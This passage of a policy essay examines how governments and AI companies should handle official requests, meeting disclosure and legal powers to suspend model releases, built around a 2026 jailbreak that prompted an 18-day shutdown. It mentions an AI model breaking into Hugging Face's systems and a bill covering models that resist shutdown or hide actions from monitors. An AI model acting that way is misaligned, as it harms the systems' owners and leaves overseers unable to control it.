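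3. Put the request in writing. Officials and Anthropic still disagree about whether the administration asked the company to delay Fable 5, and a two-line email would have settled it. Letters leak, though, and people write less frankly than they talk. In an emergency the official can call first and write within a few hours.
4. Separate the request from unrelated benefits. Someone else handles the grid connection or the contract, and the official doesn't mention it. This prevents a company from earning planning permission with an early launch. It also rules out some package deals that would have suited everyone.
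5. Disclose the request. Rivals can then check whether the same rule applies to them. Publication might help attackers or move a share price, so the official may need to wait a few weeks, or inform a legislative committee in confidence.
6. Set an end date. Temporary restrictions tend to last because nobody wants the blame for lifting them. The cost is that officials have to make their case again if the danger continues, and a stubborn company may simply wait.

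Ministers will probably resist naming the power they are using and giving up the package deals, since both weaken their bargaining position. Writing things down and setting an end date weaken it much less, so a reluctant government could start with those two steps.

Governments also need one place to receive complaints about a model. Amazon found the jailbreak in June 2026 and reported it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*. Bessent knew about Anthropic's Mythos model because big American banks planned to use it, but the Treasury neither tests models nor runs export controls. A duty officer at CAISI, the government's testing body, could have logged the report and started checking it that evening.

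### What a company should do

A company should route every government request through one named office. Otherwise, an official whom the safety team turns down can ask the chief executive instead. Chief executives will keep meeting ministers whatever the rule, so they should have to tell that office about any request the same day.

Safety staff should finish and date their risk assessment before anyone tells them what an official wants. If the official later supplies evidence, staff can add a dated note explaining what is new and whether it changes the rating. The original assessment then records what they thought beforehand, which is the evidence investigators most often lack. This won't keep politics out completely, because staff can still learn what officials want from the news.

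The office should also keep a log of who asked for what, when, which power they mentioned, and what the company answered. Company lawyers may dislike this because a court or regulator could demand the log, but it would also be some of the company's best evidence if it ever claimed coercion.

After changing a release or a safeguard, the company should publish its reasons and disclose any official request. OpenAI did part of this with GPT-5.6 when it disclosed the government's request.

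Finally, the board or an outside reviewer should examine any case where an executive overrules the safety staff after an official has been in touch. A launch can't always wait for a board meeting, so the review could follow within a week or two.

The leading developers' published rules include some relevant provisions, such as OpenAI's board review of release decisions and Anthropic's public history of policy changes, but none of these covers a phone call from a minister. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments require each developer to name the officer accountable for its safety framework and explain how it changes that framework, but it didn't propose a record of political contacts.

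The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large developers to give the Commerce Department three named contacts, one of them responsible for answering inquiries under the Act. Officials would then know whom to call, though they could still call someone else.

Outside evaluators could check whether a company follows its procedure. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed giving groups such as METR ongoing access to AI companies, similar to an employee's. Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators. An evaluator with that access could compare the contact log with the drafts of a risk report while the people involved still remember what happened.

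### What disclosure rules reveal now

Britain publishes lists of ministers' meetings with outside organisations every quarter. This is an entry from DSIT (2025), the technology department:

| Minister | Date | Organisation | Purpose of meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter Kyle | 30 July 2025 | Anthropic | "Meeting to discuss AI." |

The department's list shows only that Kyle, the technology secretary, met an AI company to discuss AI. It doesn't show whether he asked for anything, offered anything or brought an official with him. The department last updated the list on 16 December, four and a half months after the meeting.

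An entry from the following quarter is more informative. On 14 October 2025, four weeks after OpenAI announced Stargate UK, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, met the company "To discuss AI Regulation and AI Infrastructure", according to DSIT (2026). Discussing both may have been proper, but a company that wanted to trade a data centre for lighter rules would need a meeting that covered both. OpenAI later cited regulation when it paused the project, but the public still doesn't know what the two sides said about regulation in October. The department recorded the purpose of another meeting that quarter, between a minister and the head of the data protection regulator, as "Not set".

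Freedom of information requests can reveal more than the published meeting entries. DSIT (2025) listed the purpose of Kyle's meeting with Anthropic on 6 January 2025 as discussing the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. Tech.eu's *Anthropic met UK tech secretary every month in Q1* (2025) describes redacted documents on that meeting and others that quarter. The documents show that Kyle and Anthropic also discussed energy and a coming summit in Paris, and that at one meeting Kyle explained why the government was renaming the AI Safety Institute, which tests Anthropic's models. The January entry does not mention the discussion about the institute.

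People who make freedom of information requests have to know what to ask for. British and American agencies normally have 20 working days to answer, often take longer, and can withhold trade secrets and security information. They also have nothing to release about a call if nobody kept a record of it.

The British lists also leave out some of the people most likely to make such a call. According to DSIT, special advisers (ministers' political aides) have to declare gifts, hospitality and meetings with senior media figures, but not meetings with companies. Senior civil servants have a separate list, which UKTN's *DSIT officials met with Google, Anthropic to discuss AI in public services* (2025) used to count at least eight meetings with Google in the last quarter of 2024.

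Lobbying registers are even less useful, because legislators designed them to record companies influencing governments, not the reverse. Britain's register covers only consultants who lobby for clients, so OpenAI's own staff don't need to register. American companies report every quarter how much they spent, which issues they lobbied on, and which agencies or chambers of Congress they contacted. They don't have to name individual officials or say what those officials asked for.

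Governments could fix much of this by adding two columns to the meeting lists, one for what each side asked for and one for any benefit they discussed. They should also publish the lists sooner. DSIT released its list for January to March 2026 on 3 July, while the European Commission normally publishes its commissioners' meetings with lobbyists within two weeks. Fuller lists might push some conversations into private messages. A company can discourage that by refusing to act on a request until it arrives in writing.

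### Designs for a power to stop a release

Procedures like these work only if both sides follow them, and the Commerce Department didn't need Anthropic's agreement to shut down the company's models. Several proposals would have Congress decide who can stop a model, on what evidence and for how long.

Shortly before that shutdown, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for an AI regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Outside experts would test the most powerful models for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

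Anthropic's framework lists ways to provide that protection, which legislators could combine. The agency might have to ask a court for each restriction. It might be allowed to act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant risk, and not on its own opinion. It might also have to hold equally capable models to the same standards. Removing the agency's own judgment would protect companies well, but if the evaluators missed something, the agency would have to wait for them to look again.

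By November, Amodei wanted a wider power. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added speed limits on AI that improves itself, and Ortutay reports that he wants training blocked as well as deployment when safety hasn't kept up with a model's capabilities. Disclosure would matter even more for an order to stop a training run, because hardly anyone outside the company would notice it, whereas customers notice when a released model disappears.

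The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need to restrict a model temporarily. It wants mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override, whichever legal authority the president uses. An override would be difficult because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can't cancel an executive decision without passing a law, which the president can veto. A more practical rule would make every order expire after a few weeks unless Congress votes to extend it.

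The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill went to House committees on 23 July 2026 and was still there in September. It would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines this as a present or impending risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident. If the risk involves a cyber weapon, the model would qualify only if it provides help that isn't otherwise publicly available. Anthropic's tests showing that rival models found the same flaws as Fable would be directly relevant to that condition.

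The secretary could begin with a provisional order, but would first have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, or explain in writing why there was no time. The company could then demand a hearing, see all the information behind the order, and make the secretary prove the case. Every order would have to state what would get it lifted, which Lutnick's June letter apparently didn't do.

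On the same day, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a shorter bill (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the homeland security secretary order a company to restrict or shut down a model after a "covered incident". These incidents include a model resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors, or unintentionally causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage. A jailbreak isn't on the list, so the bill wouldn't have authorised the June shutdown.

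| | Anthropic's framework | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An agency, possibly only through a court | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary |
| Trigger | Missing or inadequate evaluation, or a finding of significant catastrophic risk | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already happened |
| Company's reply | Fast-track court challenge | Before the order if time allows; hearing decided within 30 days of a request | Petition within 48 hours, answered within 5 days; silence means refusal |
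| Courts | Possibly needed for every restriction | Only after a final order, except for constitutional claims | D.C. Circuit, on a petition within 60 days |
| Expiry | Emergency measures lapse unless a court upholds them | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | None stated |
| Told to Congress | Not specified | Within 3 days | A report, with no deadline |
| Largest fine | Not specified | $10 million a day | $20 million a day |

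The FRONTIER Act is the better of the two bills because it limits how long an order can last and makes the government justify it, but it still has serious gaps. The secretary would publish only final orders, and a provisional order could last 45 days with almost no court review. Fable was offline for 18 days, so one unpublished provisional order could have covered the whole period. The secretary could also choose the officer who hears the company's challenge.

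The bill's most valuable clause would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue if an official restricted its model on that ground in any other way. But an official could avoid the clause by giving a different reason. Lutnick's letter cited rules on foreign military intelligence, and a future secretary could do the same while denying that any catastrophe was imminent. Congress should extend the clause to every restriction based on what a model can do.

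OpenAI has proposed a mandatory government evaluation of models before release, but the government couldn't use it to block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would depend on CAISI having enough staff to finish on time. Officials couldn't easily abuse this design, but they also might not be able to use it to stop a dangerous model.

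### Would it become a political weapon?

Any official who can stop a release can also threaten to stop it. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* notes that under the Lieu–Moran bill, the Trump administration would decide when to use the switch. A legal limit like "imminent catastrophic risk" helps only if someone other than the secretary checks whether it has been met, and judges usually defer to the government on security.

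The usual reply is that the government already has such a power, with fewer limits. The R Street Institute warned after the June shutdown that export controls had become a standing tool against any company that "becomes inconvenient". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to win approval. Congress could reduce the danger by replacing the existing power with a narrower one, but adding a new power while keeping the old one would leave officials with both.

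Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argues for testing by university and nonprofit laboratories that have stable funding and are independent of both the AI industry and the intelligence agencies. An official would find it harder to invent a danger if several laboratories could test the same model and publish what they found.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) worries instead that AI companies would be policing themselves. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it down. That is a good reason for legislators to get advice from people who don't work for a leading developer, though it doesn't show that Anthropic's safeguards against political abuse are bad.

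### Would it slow innovation?

Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, makes an economic case against requiring government approval before AI models are released. Lyons argues that licensing would protect big companies from competition, because they can absorb compliance costs more easily than start-ups. It would also give false comfort, because testers can measure a drug's effects much better than they can predict every answer a language model will give. Lyons would rely instead on lawsuits and companies' concern for their reputations, and notes that Anthropic held back its first Mythos model without being ordered to.

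Lyons is right that a certificate can't prove a model safe. But OpenAI had the same incentives as Anthropic, and its model still broke into Hugging Face's systems. A company can also cause more damage than it can pay for, which weakens the threat of a lawsuit.

His argument about start-ups applies less to the FRONTIER Act, because developers wouldn't need approval to release a model. The emergency power would cover any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. But the bill would require continuous outside assessment only for companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

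A model's release may be the wrong time to check it. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Axios that commercial pressure would make any test before a launch "easily turn out to be rushed". She suggested assessing each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter. Regular assessments would also give ministers less reason to press for a quick result before a summit. A dangerous model might still come out between assessments, so an emergency power would remain useful.

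### Rerunning the June shutdown

Suppose Congress had passed a good procedure before June 2026. Amazon reported the jailbreak on a Thursday evening, so time in this example runs from 8 p.m. The time limits are illustrative, but an agency with staff on call could probably meet them.

| Hours | Step | Under the procedure | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Notice | Officials log Amazon's report and send it to Anthropic and CAISI | Amazon and at least five other companies contacted senior officials by the next morning |
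| 2–8 | Evidence | Anthropic and CAISI get the exact prompts and try to repeat the result | Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence |
| 8–26 | Independent testing | CAISI and an outside laboratory try the method on harder targets and on rival models | Officials set a 90-minute deadline at 1 p.m. on Friday and sent the order at 5:21 p.m.; Fable was offline by about 10 p.m. |
| 26–30 | Reply | Anthropic answers the findings in writing | No formal reply stage |
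| 30–36 | Reasons | The commerce secretary publishes a decision, with an end date for any restriction | Anthropic says the order gave no details of the threat |
| 36–84 | Appeal | A judge makes a first ruling by Monday morning | Anthropic didn't sue; the controls lasted 18 days |

While the tests ran, officials could have asked Anthropic to block hacking-related requests to Fable for everyone. Lawyers and students could have kept using it.

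If the tests had supported Anthropic, the secretary would have had little reason to suspend Fable on Saturday. If the method had unlocked something worse, Anthropic would have known by then what it had to fix to get the model back. The secretary would also have had to explain why a flaw in Fable's safeguards required taking Mythos offline.

The procedure would have been slower at the start, with a decision at 8 a.m. on Saturday, about ten hours after Fable actually went offline. If the jailbreak had been as dangerous as the administration believed, attackers could have used those hours to find flaws in banks or hospitals, and they would still have known about those flaws after Fable was taken down. Blocking hacking requests would have reduced this risk, but the jailbreak had already got past one filter and might have got past another. Sending the prompts to more testers would also have made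 a leak more likely.

Officials can roughly calculate whether the wait is worth it. Let p be the chance that the flaw is grave, h the harm per hour if it is, and c the harm per hour of a needless shutdown. The expected harm from waiting d hours is p × h × d. The expected harm from acting at once is (1 − p) × c × T, where T is how many hours a mistaken shutdown lasts. Officials should act at once if waiting has the higher expected harm, which is the case when h is more than ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (T ÷ d) times c.

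Suppose officials think there is a 10% chance that the flaw is grave. If a mistaken shutdown lasts 18 days (432 hours) and waiting takes 10 hours, they should act at once only if a grave flaw would do more than about 390 times as much harm per hour as a needless shutdown. If the procedure reverses mistakes within 10 hours, that threshold falls to 9 times. Officials who can correct an error quickly can justify acting sooner, so a fast appeal helps them as well as the company.

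The procedure should let the secretary skip the usual steps and suspend a model immediately if testers see it finding serious unknown flaws, or if someone is already using the jailbreak. The suspension should last at most 72 hours, and the secretary should have to give written reasons within 24. Officials will be tempted to overuse this exception, so they should have to publish how often they use it and how often the tests later supported their decision.

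All of this would require a testing body that operates on weekends and an agreed way to grade jailbreaks. Anthropic and the administration began discussing such a grading method while the models were still offline, according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026).
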